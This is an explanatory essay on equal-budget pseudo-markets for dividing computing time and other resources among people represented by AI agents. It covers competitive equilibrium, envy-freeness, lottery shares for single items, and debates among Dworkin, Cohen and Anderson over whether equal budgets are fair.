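# Equal-budget pseudo-markets for allocating resources among AI agents that represent people

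## How an equal-budget pseudo-market works

A pseudo-market divides scarce resources among people using prices but no money. An operator gives each participant a budget of tokens, which are worth nothing outside the mechanism. Each item has a price in tokens, and each participant gets the combination they like best within their budget. Echenique, Miralles and Zhang (2020), in *Constrained Pseudo-Market Equilibrium*, trace the idea to 1979, when the economists Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proposed it as a way to assign one indivisible good to each person. Universities have since used pseudo-markets to allocate places in courses, and food banks have used token currencies to distribute donations.

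*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes giving every user of an AI assistant the same amount of a virtual currency, on the model of an auction that the philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined. The assistants would then use the currency to bid for computing power, datasets or early execution of their tasks.

### Terms and roles

An equal-budget pseudo-market has three parties. A *person* is a human whose interests count and who has a right to a budget. An *agent* is the AI system that reports preferences or places bids for that person. (Economists use "agent" for any participant in a market, so most of their theorems about agents are theorems about persons in the terms used here.) The *operator* issues the tokens, lists the goods, sets the rules and, in many designs, computes the prices. Budgets belong to persons, so if Ana runs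 five agents, they share one budget. If the operator gave each agent its own budget, whoever ran the most agents would get the most tokens.

Here, a token is always a unit of currency. In AI, "token" also means a fragment of text that a language model reads or writes and that providers charge for. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) is about budgets of text tokens.

A *bundle* is any combination of goods, and its cost is the sum of each good's quantity times its price. A person's *demand* at given prices is their favorite bundle, or bundles if several tie, among those that cost no more than their budget. A *competitive equilibrium* is a set of prices together with an allocation in which everyone receives a bundle they demand and the total handed out equals the supply. *Fair Allocation through Competitive Equilibrium from Generic Incomes* (Babaioff, Nisan and Talgam-Cohen, 2019) states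 the first condition as a requirement that any bundle a person would prefer to the one they receive costs more than their budget. When all budgets are equal, the equilibrium is called a *competitive equilibrium from equal incomes*, or CEEI.

The market uses prices, even though the currency is make-believe, because every hour of computing that Ana takes is an hour Ben cannot have. According to Echenique and colleagues, the price makes Ana take that loss into account when she chooses, because buying a scarce item leaves her less to spend on the others on the list.

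### An example with two people

Suppose the operator has 100 hours of computing time and 100 priority slots, each of which moves one task to the front of a queue. Ana values an hour at 2 and a slot at 1. Ben values each at 1. Values add up, so 10 hours and 10 slots are worth 30 to Ana and 20 to Ben. The operator can split both goods as finely as needed. Each person has 100 tokens.

Leftover tokens are useless, so both people spend all of theirs. Together they spend 200 tokens on 100 hours and 100 slots, so the price of an hour and the price of a slot must add up to 2 tokens, but their ratio is not yet determined.

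- If an hour cost less than a slot, both people would buy only hours, and nobody would take the slots.
- If an hour cost more than two slots, both would buy only slots.
- If an hour cost exactly two slots, the prices would be 4/3 and 2/3, and Ben alone would want 150 slots when there are 100.
- If the ratio lay strictly between one and two, Ana would buy only hours and Ben only slots. With 100 tokens each and 100 units of each good, both prices would have to be 1, which contradicts the assumption.

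The remaining possibility is that both prices are 1. Ana takes all 100 hours. Ben is equally happy with any 100 units, and takes the 100 slots.

If everything were split in half, each would get fifty hours and fifty slots, worth 150 to Ana and 100 to Ben. The market raises Ana to 200 and leaves Ben at 100, so Ana gets the whole gain from trade even though their budgets are equal. Ben can never end up with less than the equal split is worth to him, because half of everything always costs half of all the tokens, which is his budget.

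Now change the budgets and leave the tastes alone.

| Tokens (Ana / Ben) | Price of an hour | Price of a slot | Ana gets | Ben gets | Worth to Ana | Worth to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 hours | 100 slots | 200 | 100 |
| 110 / 90 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 100 hours | 100 slots | 200 | 100 |
| 180 / 20 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 100 hours, 70 slots | 30 slots | 270 | 30 |

With 180 tokens against 20, Ana buys all the hours for about 133 tokens and spends the other 47 or so on slots. Ben's 20 tokens buy 30 slots. He would much rather have Ana's bundle, which is worth 170 to him. But a modest inequality can change the prices without changing who gets what, as in the middle row. In this market, the allocation stays the same until Ana holds more than two thirds of the tokens.

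### Why equal budgets prevent envy

An allocation is *envy-free* if no one prefers another person's bundle to their own. Economists usually credit this test to Duncan Foley, who proposed it in 1967, but *Fair Allocation Rules* (Thomson 2007) points out that Jan Tinbergen had discussed it in 1953 after conversations with the physicist Paul Ehrenfest. Each person judges all the bundles by their own preferences, so the test doesn't require comparing people's happiness, such as whether Ana enjoys an hour more than Ben does.

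CEEI passes the test. Ben's budget is the same size as Ana's, so he could have bought the bundle she bought. In equilibrium, Ben has the best bundle he could buy, so he cannot prefer hers.

When budgets differ, this reasoning rules out envy only by the richer person. Ana, with 180 tokens, could have bought Ben's 20-token bundle and chose not to, so she does not envy him, but he may envy her. *On No-Envy and Fair Allocations in General Equilibrium Theory* (Hervés-Beloso, Khan and Moreno-Garcia, 2025) shows that if two people have the same tastes, always want more and face positive prices, the one with less to spend will envy the other. When tastes differ, as in the 110/90 market, there may be no envy. Unequal budgets can therefore produce an envy-free result in particular cases, but equal budgets let the operator promise one before knowing what anyone wants.

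### Why the equilibrium is efficient

Avoiding envy is easy on its own, since nobody envies anyone if everything is split equally or thrown away. Varian (1974), in *Equity, envy, and efficiency*, therefore called allocations "fair" only if they are both envy-free and *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other allocation would make someone better off without making anyone worse off.

Suppose such an improvement on the equilibrium existed. Anyone who gains from it would receive a bundle that costs more than their budget, since otherwise they would have bought it already. Everyone else would receive a bundle that costs at least their budget, since if it cost less, they could have bought it, added something with the leftover tokens, and been better off. The new allocation would therefore cost more than all the tokens in the market. This is impossible, because the goods and prices are the same,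 and in equilibrium those goods cost exactly what people spent. In the example, the 100 hours and 100 slots cost 200 tokens in total however the operator divides them.

This second argument doesn't depend on equal budgets. The 180/20 outcome is also efficient, and so is giving everything to Ana, because efficiency only rules out waste. The budgets determine how much each person gets.

Both arguments also assume that an equilibrium exists. Thomson gives standard sufficient conditions: finely divisible goods, people who always want more, and preferences under which a mixture of two equally good bundles is at least as good as either. Someone who can use either 100 hours or none violates the last condition. Indivisible items can also prevent an equilibrium, because two people with equal budgets who want the same single item will both demand it at any price they can afford. The "added something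 with the change" step fails if a person can use only one item. *Hardness of Approximate Hylland-Zeckhauser Equilibria* (Braverman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fixes this by having each person take the cheapest of their equally good options.

### How it differs from an auction, a queue and a lottery

In an auction for money, bidders weigh the item against everything else their money could buy, so a rich bidder gives up less by bidding high. If Ana were rich enough, she could outbid Ben on both hours and slots. In an equal-budget pseudo-market, outbidding him on hours leaves her less to bid on slots.

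Without money, the mechanism can't measure who wants things more overall. If all of Ana's values were multiplied by ten, her purchases would stay the same, because they depend only on the ratios between her values. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (Aziz and Brown, 2020) gives a small example. One person values two divisible items at 3 and 2, another values them at 1 and 0, and each has a budget of 1. The equilibrium prices are 6/5 and 4/5. The first person gets all of the second item and one sixth of the first. The other five sixths go to the second person, who reported a lower value for it. This is the right result by the mechanism's own standard, since the second person has no use for the other item.

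A queue allocates resources by order of arrival. If Ben's agent connected a millisecond early and could take any 100 units, it might take the hours, which would make Ben no better off and Ana worse off by 100. A plain lottery removes the advantage of arriving first, but it is still wasteful because tossing a coin for each unit gives both people, on average, the equal split that the market improved on.

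Letting people choose in random order is better than either, though Braverman and colleagues note that methods based on rankings lose information about how strong preferences are. Ana ranks hours above slots whether she values an hour at 2 slots or at 50. In the 180/20 market, Ben gets 30 slots if she values an hour at 2 slots. If she values it at 50, she spends all 180 of her tokens on hours, the price of a slot falls to 0.2 tokens, and Ben's 20 tokens buy all 100 slots.

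### Reporting to a solver and bidding live

Ben's wishes can be turned into a purchase in two ways. In *central reporting*, each agent sends the operator a description of what its person wants, and a program called the central solver finds the prices and calculates what each budget buys. The agent never picks a quantity or reacts to a price. In *live bidding*, agents spend tokens while the market is open, and their bids determine the prices. Tomašev and colleagues describe live bidding. Most theorems about pseudo-markets concern central reporting and do not automatically apply to live bidding.

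Equal budgets can still leave envy under a simple live rule, in which each agent divides its tokens between the two goods and each good is shared out in proportion to the tokens bid on it. Suppose Ana's agent puts all 100 tokens on hours and Ben's puts 50 on each good. Ana receives 66⅔ hours, worth 133⅓ to her. Ben receives 33⅓ hours and every slot, a bundle worth 166⅔ to Ana, so she envies him. She could have afforded his bundle at the final prices, but her agent had to commit before it knew them. The no-envy argument requires everyone to have chosen the best bundle they could afford at the final prices. A solver ensures this, at least for the preferences it receives. It also breaks ties, whereas live prices of 1 and 1 in the first example would not have stopped Ben's agent from asking for hours.

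Central reporting has its own weaknesses. The guarantee covers what the agent reported, which may not be what the person wants. If Ana's agent swaps her two values by mistake, she gets the slots, and the allocation is envy-free according to the reports even though she would gladly trade with Ben. Tomašev and colleagues phrase their fairness test in two ways, that no user envies another or that no agent does on its user's behalf, and this allocation passes only the second. An agent can also gain by misreporting. Suppose Ben's agent knows Ana's values and reports that an hour is worth 1.5 to Ben. The solver then sets prices of 1.2 per hour and 0.8 per slot. Ana's budget buys only 83⅓ hours, and Ben gets the other 16⅔ as well as all the slots. By his true values, the worth of his allocation rises from 100 to 116⅔.

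Central reporting and live bidding reward different skills. Under central reporting, an agent does better mainly by describing its person's preferences more accurately or by guessing what others will report. Live bidding also rewards forecasting, timing and reaction speed, and Tomašev and colleagues concede that more capable agents may bid better. Central reporting is also easier to check because, as Babaioff and colleagues observe, an operator can publish the prices and participants can then verify that they were treated equally. The case for live bidding is mostly practical. Tomašev and colleagues argue that collecting and acting on everyone's preferences can overwhelm any single coordinator, and people's wants change faster than anyone can report them.

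### The designer's decisions

The designer of an equal-budget pseudo-market first decides whether equal budgets are fair for the case at hand. The type of goods then narrows the choice of mechanism, since finely divisible hours, single items, bundles of whole items, resources that recur daily and chores each call for a different one. Next, the designer sets the budgets, equal or weighted, and finds a way to ensure that each person holds exactly one. The operator has to learn what people want, through their agents or directly, and find prices that clear the market or come close. Before relying on the result, the designer should test whether anyone can gain by misreporting and how much a more capable agent gains for its person, and set limits on collusion, side payments and resale. The steps follow this order only roughly. If the tests show that misreporting helps, the designer may have to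 reconsider the mechanism, and if the market is too large to solve centrally, the designer may have to use live bidding even where collecting reports would have been preferable.

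## Deciding whether equal token budgets are a fair rule

Equal budgets prevent envy, but we need a further argument to show that an allocation without envy is just. Ronald Dworkin's 1981 essay "What is Equality? Part 2: Equality of Resources" gives the best-known one, which supports equal budgets under conditions that many real markets don't meet.

### Dworkin's island

Dworkin imagines shipwrecked people on an uninhabited island who agree to divide its resources equally. Each gets the same number of clamshells, which have no other use, to bid in an auction of everything on the island. In the account given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2002), the auction ends only when no one wants to change their bids, given what everyone else has bid. The result is a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, with clamshells as the tokens.

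The result is envy-free, so it passes what Dworkin called the *envy test*. He did not think passing was enough to make a division fair, because identical bundles pass too. Suppose someone trades all the island's goods for plovers' eggs and old claret, then gives everyone the same number of eggs and bottles. Nobody envies anyone else's bundle, but a person who hates eggs and claret can fairly complain. In an auction, that person's bids would have influenced how the goods were divided and priced.

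Equal token budgets can be unfair if the pseudo-market doesn't sell what some people need. If the operator sells only image-generation time and Ben works with text, his 100 tokens are of little use to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about money, arguing that equal purchasing power is a trivial kind of equality in an economy that produces only knick-knacks. So whoever chooses the list of goods has a lot of influence over how fair the market is.

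Dworkin measures a person's share by what other people would give up to have it, and prices in the auction reflect that. In the market for hours and slots, Ana got goods worth 200 to her and Ben got goods worth 100 to him. By this measure their shares are equal, because each bundle cost 100 tokens. Dworkin rejected the idea that justice requires equal satisfaction.

Dworkin wanted a distribution that is "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive", phrases quoted in the book review *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000). Ana can fairly end up with more than Ben if she invests while he consumes, but equality requires a correction if she has more because she was born with talents that pay well. Dworkin divides luck in a similar way. *Option luck* is the outcome of a gamble that a person could have declined, such as buying shares. *Brute luck*, the only kind he wants to correct for,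 is the outcome of risks that nobody chose to take, such as a falling meteorite.

Equal budgets are easier to defend when no participant has an obvious prior claim to more than the rest. That was true on the island, where nobody owned anything before the auction, and is also true of places in university courses and food donated to a food bank. But if Ana paid for half the servers in a data center, equal budgets would give other people what was already hers. She could object, as the libertarian Robert Nozick did to equal incomes, that they violate property rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Michael Walzer the related objection that people who start with equal money soon make it unequal through their own choices, so keeping it equal requires constant interference. That objection matters less here because an operator can issue new tokens every month without taking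 anything from anyone.

### People who need more for the same result

Suppose computing time is the only good, and Ben is blind. His agent has to describe every image and page layout, so a task that takes Ana's agent one hour of computing takes Ben's agent two. With equal tokens, each person gets 100 hours, and Ana completes 100 tasks while Ben completes 50. This allocation passes the envy test, because swapping his 100 hours for hers would not help him.

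Counting eyesight as part of the bundle doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Ben is blind and would give up 50 hours to be able to see. Ana can see, but she works only with sound and would give up no hours for sight. Ben envies Ana unless he gets at least 50 more hours than she does, but Ana envies Ben if he gets any more at all, so no division of the hours satisfies both of them. Economists had developed the envy test for goods that can change hands. Hal Varian responded to Dworkin in 1985 with an essay that, according to its *Editors' Note*, assesses Dworkin's attempt to extend the theory.

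Dworkin therefore uses both the envy test, which the philosopher Matthew Clayton explains covers "impersonal" resources such as land, and a hypothetical insurance scheme, which reduces inequalities in "personal" resources such as health and talent. In the scheme, people with equal budgets know how common a disability is and how it affects those who have it, but not whether they will have it themselves. They decide how much insurance to buy. Everyone pays the premium, and those who turn out to have the disability collect. A real government should then tax and compensate people at the level the average person would have chosen. The same reasoning applies to talent, where people insure against having skills that fetch a low price.

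Suppose 100 people share 10,000 hours, and ten of them need two hours per task, as Ben does. If everyone had insured themselves to complete the same number of tasks whether or not they needed two hours for each, everyone would give up about 9.1 hours as a premium, and the ten would divide the 909 hours collected.

| What people would have chosen | Hours without / with the disability | Tasks without / with the disability | Average tasks per person |
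|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance (equal tokens) | 100 / 100 | 100 / 50 | 95 |
| Insurance that equalizes results | 90.9 / 181.8 | 90.9 / 90.9 | 90.9 |
| Whatever maximizes expected tasks | 111.1 / 0 | 111.1 / 0 | 100 |

The last row illustrates an objection by the economist John Roemer. A person without the disability completes one task per hour, while a person with it completes half a task. Someone who wants to complete as many tasks as possible on average would therefore insure in reverse, giving up every hour if they are disabled in order to have more if they are not. A more cautious person, for whom going from 50 tasks to 100 matters as much as going from 100 to 200, would buy no insurance. Only someone even more cautious would choose to transfer any hours to Ben. Each choice may be reasonable as a gamble, but it would be perverse to take hours away from Ben because of such a gamble.

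Another objection is that the insurance is imaginary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Sally, who grew up in poverty and became paraplegic after a ski accident. It is hard to see why her compensation should depend on what an average person would have bought in circumstances that never existed. In *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets*, Fleurbaey (2006) goes further, arguing that people should never be held responsible for either brute luck or option luck, though his criteria sometimes lead to similar policies.

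The main argument for insurance is that it limits compensation. Under a rule that equalized results, if one person in the hundred needed 1,000 hours per task while everyone else needed one, that person would get 91% of the hours and everyone would complete about nine tasks. Few people would pay a premium high enough to cover that. An operator can learn from the thought experiment without running it. Since equal tokens alone do nothing to help Ben, it could give him a larger budget, or supply the image descriptions free of charge and keep budgets equal for everything else.

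### Expensive tastes

Suppose ten people have 100 tokens each to spend on a shared supply of 100 hours of computing and 100 priority slots. Nine of them want only hours, and the tenth wants only slots. An hour then costs 9 tokens and a slot costs 1. Each of the nine gets about 11 hours, and the tenth gets all 100 slots. Nobody would prefer another person's share, but the tenth person does well only because nobody else wants slots.

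Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, thought this unfair to people who can't help what they like. He describes Paul, who loves photography but can't afford it, and Fred, who loves fishing and can easily afford it. Paul could afford to fish too, so the pair passes the envy test. But Paul hates fishing, and he didn't choose to hate it. Cohen would subsidize his photography, much as towns subsidize leisure facilities.

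Neither Cohen nor Dworkin would subsidize Louis, Dworkin's example of someone who has taught himself to need ancient claret and plovers' eggs to be as happy as other people. Dworkin objects that Louis would be taking more than a fair share of resources, and Cohen objects that Louis chose the taste. Dworkin compensates people for what they lack and leaves them responsible for what they want, while Cohen compensates them for bad luck in either. Cohen would therefore help someone who needs heavy sweaters and a lot of fuel to feel as warm as everyone else, even if they were otherwise just as healthy and capable.

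Dworkin holds people responsible for the ambitions they are glad to have, but he treats cravings they wish to be rid of as handicaps. Cohen answers that Paul may be glad to love photography and regret only what it costs. This seems right, and it leaves Dworkin without a good reason to refuse Paul compensation. *Luck Egalitarianism* (2009) defends the envy test against many of the objections from critics it calls "welfarist", who judge shares by how well people's lives go.

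But Cohen's rule is much harder to run than Dworkin's. An operator would have to find out which tastes people chose, and any agent could report that its person can't help wanting the most expensive hours. Cohen accepts that avoiding intrusive surveillance could be a reason to stop short of full equality of welfare. Ignoring where tastes come from is a reasonable simplification in a market for computing time, where a person's happiness rarely depends on the outcome, but it would be harder to defend in a market for heating.

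Roemer questioned whether choice can determine which losses are fair, as both philosophers claim. People's ability to choose well depends on their genes and upbringing, which they didn't choose, so a bad gamble may be only the result of earlier bad luck. AI agents add another difficulty. If Ben's agent spends his whole budget on a useless dataset, Ben didn't make that gamble himself. He may have chosen the agent, or it may have been the only one he could afford. Dworkin's argument for letting losses stand is strongest when the person approved the purchase and understood the risk.

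### Equality of standing

Elizabeth Anderson rejected the approach that Dworkin and Cohen share. In *What is the Point of Equality?* (1999), she complains that defining equality as an "envy-free" distribution "feeds the suspicion that the motive behind egalitarian policies is mere envy". This is a weak objection to the test, because Ben can prefer Ana's bundle without resenting her.

Her other objections are more serious. Sobel (1999), in a commentary on her article, reports that she criticizes "starting gate" theories, which give people fair prospects at the start of adult life and then leave them to the consequences of their choices. She also thinks it insulting for a state to compensate people for being stupid or ugly, because the state would first have to declare them so. She wants the state to permanently guarantee everyone the capacities they need to live as equal citizens. This guarantee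 would cover even a reckless hang-glider who needs a wheelchair after a crash, and nobody could trade it away.

Suppose Ana spends her monthly tokens in the first week and then needs computing time to contest an eviction. Dworkin's view treats the shortage as the result of her own choice, while Anderson's holds that she should still be able to defend her home. An operator can accommodate Anderson's view by keeping a basic service outside the market and using tokens for the rest. Anderson's argument gives no particular reason to object to equal tokens for goods people don't need to live as equals.

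Sobel asks what happens if someone sells the free wheelchair, spends the money on alcohol, and comes back for another. He suspects the state would eventually stop replacing it. A basic computing allowance would raise the same problem. Even if Ana couldn't transfer her allowance, she could have her agent do paid work for somebody else, then claim she had no computing left for the eviction case. The operator could restrict the allowance to certain uses, but then it would have to decide which of her needs count.

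### Tokens, money or equal rations

Money lets people show how much they want something by giving up things outside the market, but a dollar is a smaller sacrifice for a rich person. Suppose one priority slot is for sale, and we measure need by how many days' pay someone would give up for it. Ana would give up one day's pay, which is $150. Ben would give up half a day's pay, which is $200. Ben wins, although Ana needs the slot more. If she needed it enough to give up two days' pay, she would bid $300 and win. Money works well when needs differ more than incomes, and badly when the reverse is true. The economist Martin Weitzman compared prices with rationing on these grounds in 1977.

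With equal tokens, Ben's salary makes no difference. But if that slot is the only thing for sale and leftover tokens are worthless, both agents bid all 100 tokens, and the operator has to toss a coin. If computing time is the only good, everyone spends all their tokens on it and gets the same amount. A lottery would work as well in the first case, and an equal ration in the second. Tokens improve on rationing only when people can give up one thing for another, either because several goods are for sale or because they can save tokens for later.

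Confining people's trade-offs to the token market can leave everyone worse off. Suppose the only good is 100 hours, each worth $10 to Ana and $1 to Ben. Equal tokens give them 50 hours each, worth $500 to her and $50 to him. If the operator instead charged $4 an hour and divided the proceeds equally, Ana would buy all 100 hours for $400 and get $200 back. She would be $800 better off than with nothing and Ben would have $200 in cash, so both would prefer this to the tokens. Ben would prefer it even if he valued an hour at only $1 because he was poor.

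So unequal wealth is not a complete argument against using money, at least when the operator can share out the proceeds. A designer who chooses tokens needs another reason. One is that cash attracts people who have no use for the goods. For example, a university that paid students to leave places in a course empty would soon have many applicants for those places. Another reason, which applies to essential services, is Anderson's view that what citizens owe each other does not depend on what the recipient would rather have. Neither reason is obviously decisive for ordinary computing time.

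### The proposal for AI agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev and colleagues, September 2025) adapts the island auction to a world in which some people have better AI agents than others. The market would sell computing power, proprietary datasets, early execution of tasks, specialized tools and components of models, but not the agents themselves. Agents would bid from equal budgets with their users' explicit permission, and larger bids might need further approval. The bids would determine prices, but the proposal leaves the auction rules open.

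In Tomašev and colleagues' version of the envy test, no user should prefer another user's goods *and unspent currency* to their own. Counting unspent currency makes sense only if it keeps its value, as it does in one of their examples. Two assistants want to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One gives way, and the other compensates it in virtual currency, which the first can spend on something its user cares about more. People can then trade off what they want today against what they may want next week, which a market with worthless leftovers doesn't allow. Users' balances will also drift apart, although Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the operator could release new credits from time to time.

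Bids are expected to reflect how strongly users want things, so that resources go to their "highest-value uses". With equal budgets, bids do this only in a limited sense, because they show what each person wants most but not who wants things more overall.

Tomašev and colleagues describe the outcome as endowment-insensitive because every user has the same amount to spend, but Dworkin's auction needed the insurance scheme to be endowment-insensitive. Equal currency cancels differences in wealth, but not differences in what people can do with what they buy. Even the differences in wealth are cancelled only if nobody can buy more currency with ordinary money, an exchange that Tomašev and colleagues consider possible under regulation.

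The researchers partly concede this, writing that more capable agents, besides bidding better, may use resources more efficiently, and that an unfair competition is unlikely to have a fair outcome. Greater efficiency raises the same problem as Ben's disability. If his agent needs two hours for a task that Ana's agent finishes in one, he gets half as much done with the same number of tokens, even if both agents bid perfectly. A central solver could remove the advantage of clever bidding, but not the advantage of greater efficiency.

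Tomašev and colleagues also raise the case of people who have no agent or don't want one to take part. They say that additional mechanisms would have to account for these people's preferences, but they don't specify any. If 20 of 100 people are in this position and the operator divides 10,000 hours among the other 80, each participant gets 125 hours instead of 100. No participant envies another, but the 20 who are left out get nothing. At a minimum, the operator should count everyone who is entitled to the goods before it decides that the allocation is fair, and offer them a way to spend their tokens without an AI agent.

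### Equal shares of computing for citizens

Other proposals would give people computing power directly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a "universal basic compute", in which everyone would get a share of the computing power behind a future model and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*. A September 2024 opinion piece in CoinDesk presented the idea as an alternative to handing out money.

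In 2026 the debate turned to people who can't afford enough AI. Wheeler (2026), in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'*, argues that falling prices alone won't close the gap. Tokens here are units of text, not currency. In August, Kevin Frazier proposed a "Token Floor" in *To Avoid a Tokenocracy, Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, published by Tech Policy Press. The US Treasury would buy AI services in bulk, and people would receive a monthly allocation to spend with any certified provider. A charge on large AI developers' revenue or an existing broadband subsidy fund could pay for it.

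Senator Bernie Sanders would instead give the public part ownership of AI companies. He proposes a one-time 50% tax on the stock of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which the companies would pay in shares (Fortune, June 2026). A public fund would hold the shares, vote on company decisions, and eventually send people checks. Someone who has no use for AI would benefit from a check but not from Frazier's allocation.

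None of these plans is a pseudo-market. Altman's slice is an equal ration that people could resell, so the hours would tend to go to whoever would pay most, and the sellers would keep the money. Frazier's allocation works like a voucher that people spend at the providers' prices. That may be enough while providers can serve everyone, but if too many people want the same computing power on a Monday morning, vouchers don't determine who goes first. In a pseudo-market, Monday morning would cost more tokens than Sunday night, and people who could wait would have more left to spend on other things.

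## Dividing single items by lottery shares

An operator can split computing hours finely, but not a reserved machine, a dormitory room or a job. If Ana and Ben have equal budgets and both want the same machine, no price can settle which of them gets it. *The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) solves this by selling chances of getting each item. Ana might buy a 60% chance of the machine, and a draw at the end decides who gets it.

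The lottery-share method was designed with a real case in mind, the placement of Harvard College freshmen in residential houses. In 1977 Harvard began giving priority at each house to students who had listed it first. A student who expected too many others to choose her favorite house could then do better by listing her second choice first, and administrators believed that many students did this.

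### From reports to a draw

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each need one of three bookings on a machine, in the morning (item a), afternoon (b) or night (c). Ana and Ben value these at 1, 0.9 and 0, and Carla values them at 1, 0.1 and 0. Everyone likes the morning best, but Ana and Ben would be nearly as happy with the afternoon.

Each agent first reports its person's three numbers, which describe how that person would choose between gambles. Ana's 0.9 for the afternoon means that she is indifferent between getting the afternoon for certain and taking a gamble with a 90% chance of the morning and a 10% chance of the night. Economists call such numbers von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. The value of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by probability.

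The solver then sets a price for each item, and a fraction of an item costs that fraction of its price. Everyone has a budget of 1 and must end up with exactly one item, so the solver buys each person the most valuable lottery that costs no more than 1 and whose probabilities add up to 1.

Requiring each person's chances to add up to one changes what people buy. Vazirani and Yannakakis (2020), in *Computational Complexity of the Hylland-Zeckhauser Scheme for One-Sided Matching Markets*, describe someone with a budget of 1 who values one good at 10 and another at 2, when their prices are 2 and 0.1. If she could use any quantity, she would buy ten units of the cheap good. Since she can use only one item, she buys a 9/19 chance of the expensive good and a 10/19 chance of the cheap one, which together cost her whole budget.

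The market clears when the chances people buy of each item add up to the number of copies available. In the booking example, this happens at prices of 30/19 for the morning, 27/19 for the afternoon and 0 for the night. Carla spends her whole budget on the morning and gets a 19/30 chance of it. Ana and Ben get the same value per token from the morning and the afternoon, so many lotteries are equally good for them, and the solver picks ones that make the chances for each slot add up to the number of copies.

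| | Morning (a) | Afternoon (b) | Night (c) | Expected utility | Under an equal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 11/60 | 30/60 | 19/60 | 0.633 | 0.633 |
| Ben | 11/60 | 30/60 | 19/60 | 0.633 | 0.633 |
| Carla | 38/60 | 0 | 22/60 | 0.633 | 0.367 |

The last column shows the value each person could expect from a one-third chance of every item. Compared with that equal lottery, only Carla gains. Ana and Ben trade some of their chance at the morning for a better chance at the afternoon, which leaves them no better or worse off. As in the market for hours and slots, nobody can do worse than an equal split, which here is the equal lottery.

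Hylland and Zeckhauser proved that market-clearing prices always exist, and that at least one of them can be zero. People who run out of tokens can then fill the rest of their lottery with the free item. *Settling the Complexity of Hylland–Zeckhauser Equilibria* (2026) addresses the harder problem of computing the prices.

Finally, the operator has to turn the table into an actual assignment. It can't draw for each person separately, because Ana and Ben would both draw the afternoon a quarter of the time. But the mathematicians Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann proved that any table of probabilities whose rows and columns all add up to one is a mixture of definite assignments. Here, four are enough:

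| Probability | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19/60 | Afternoon | Night | Morning |
| 19/60 | Night | Afternoon | Morning |
| 11/60 | Morning | Afternoon | Night |
| 11/60 | Afternoon | Morning | Night |

One draw among these four gives everyone exactly the chances they bought. In a large market, the operator can use Hylland and Zeckhauser's procedure, which settles the table a few entries at a time. For example, the operator could move 19/60 of Carla's chance from morning to night and the same amount of Ana's from night to morning, or move 11/60 the other way for both. If the operator picks the first change with probability 11/30 and the second with probability 19/30, nobody's chances change on average. Either change reduces at least one entry to zero, so repeating the step eventually leaves each person with one item.

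### Why ties go to the cheapest lottery

Suppose Ana and Ben are the only people in a market for one new machine and one old one. Ana values them equally, while Ben values the new machine at 1 and the old one at 0. If the new machine costs 2 and the old one is free, Ben can afford only a half chance of the new machine. Because every lottery is equally good for Ana, the solver might give her the other half chance. The market clears and both people have the best lottery they can afford, yet half the time Ben gets the old machine, even though Ana would have been just as happy to take it.

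Hylland and Zeckhauser therefore require the solver to choose the cheapest of a person's equally good lotteries. Ana then gets the old machine for free. Half of the new machine is left unsold, so its price has to fall. At a price of 1, Ben can buy all of it.

Ana has no reason of her own to pick the cheaper lottery, since she can't use leftover tokens. Echenique and colleagues point out that without the rule, one equilibrium can be better than another for some people and worse for nobody.

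### Comparison with rules that use rankings

Real mechanisms usually ask people to rank items rather than report utilities, because preferences over lotteries are often hard to obtain, as Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez explain in *Ordinal Efficiency and Dominated Sets of Assignments*. In *random serial dictatorship*, people choose in a random order, each taking their favorite remaining item. Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2001) proposed another mechanism, *probabilistic serial*, in *A new solution to the random assignment problem*. It divides each item into probability shares. Everyone takes shares of their favorite item at the same speed, and when it runs out, they move on to their next favorite that is still available. The share of an item a person takes is their chance of getting it.

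Ana, Ben and Carla all rank the bookings the same way, so both rules give them the equal lottery, and Carla doesn't get the gain. These rules can also leave everyone worse off than another lottery would. In an example from Hylland and Zeckhauser, two people value three positions at 100, 10 and 0, and a third values them at 100, 80 and 0. Choosing in random order gives them expected utilities of 36⅔, 36⅔ and 60. If the third person took the second position for certain and the others tossed a coin for the first, the three would get 50, 50 and 80. Prices of 2, 1 and 0 produce this result.

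The loss can't be seen after the draw because all three people have the same ranking, so no final assignment can be improved for one person without hurting another. An assignment is efficient *ex post* if it passes this test after the draw, and *ex ante* if no other set of lotteries would have been better for someone and worse for nobody. Ex ante efficiency implies ex post efficiency, because if a possible final assignment were wasteful, the operator could shift its probability to a better one. The Hylland–Zeckhauser mechanism achieves both if the reports are honest.

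Probabilistic serial satisfies a condition between the two, which Bogomolnaia and Moulin call *ordinal efficiency*. It means that no trade of chances would benefit everyone, judging by their rankings alone. Random serial dictatorship can fail this condition. Suppose two people prefer the morning to the afternoon, two prefer the afternoon to the morning, and all four prefer both to two night bookings. Under random serial dictatorship, each person has a 5/12 chance of their favorite and a 1/12 chance of their second choice. They would all prefer to trade their second-choice chances with each other, which would give each of them a 1/2 chance of their favorite. Probabilistic serial gives them that 1/2 chance without a trade.

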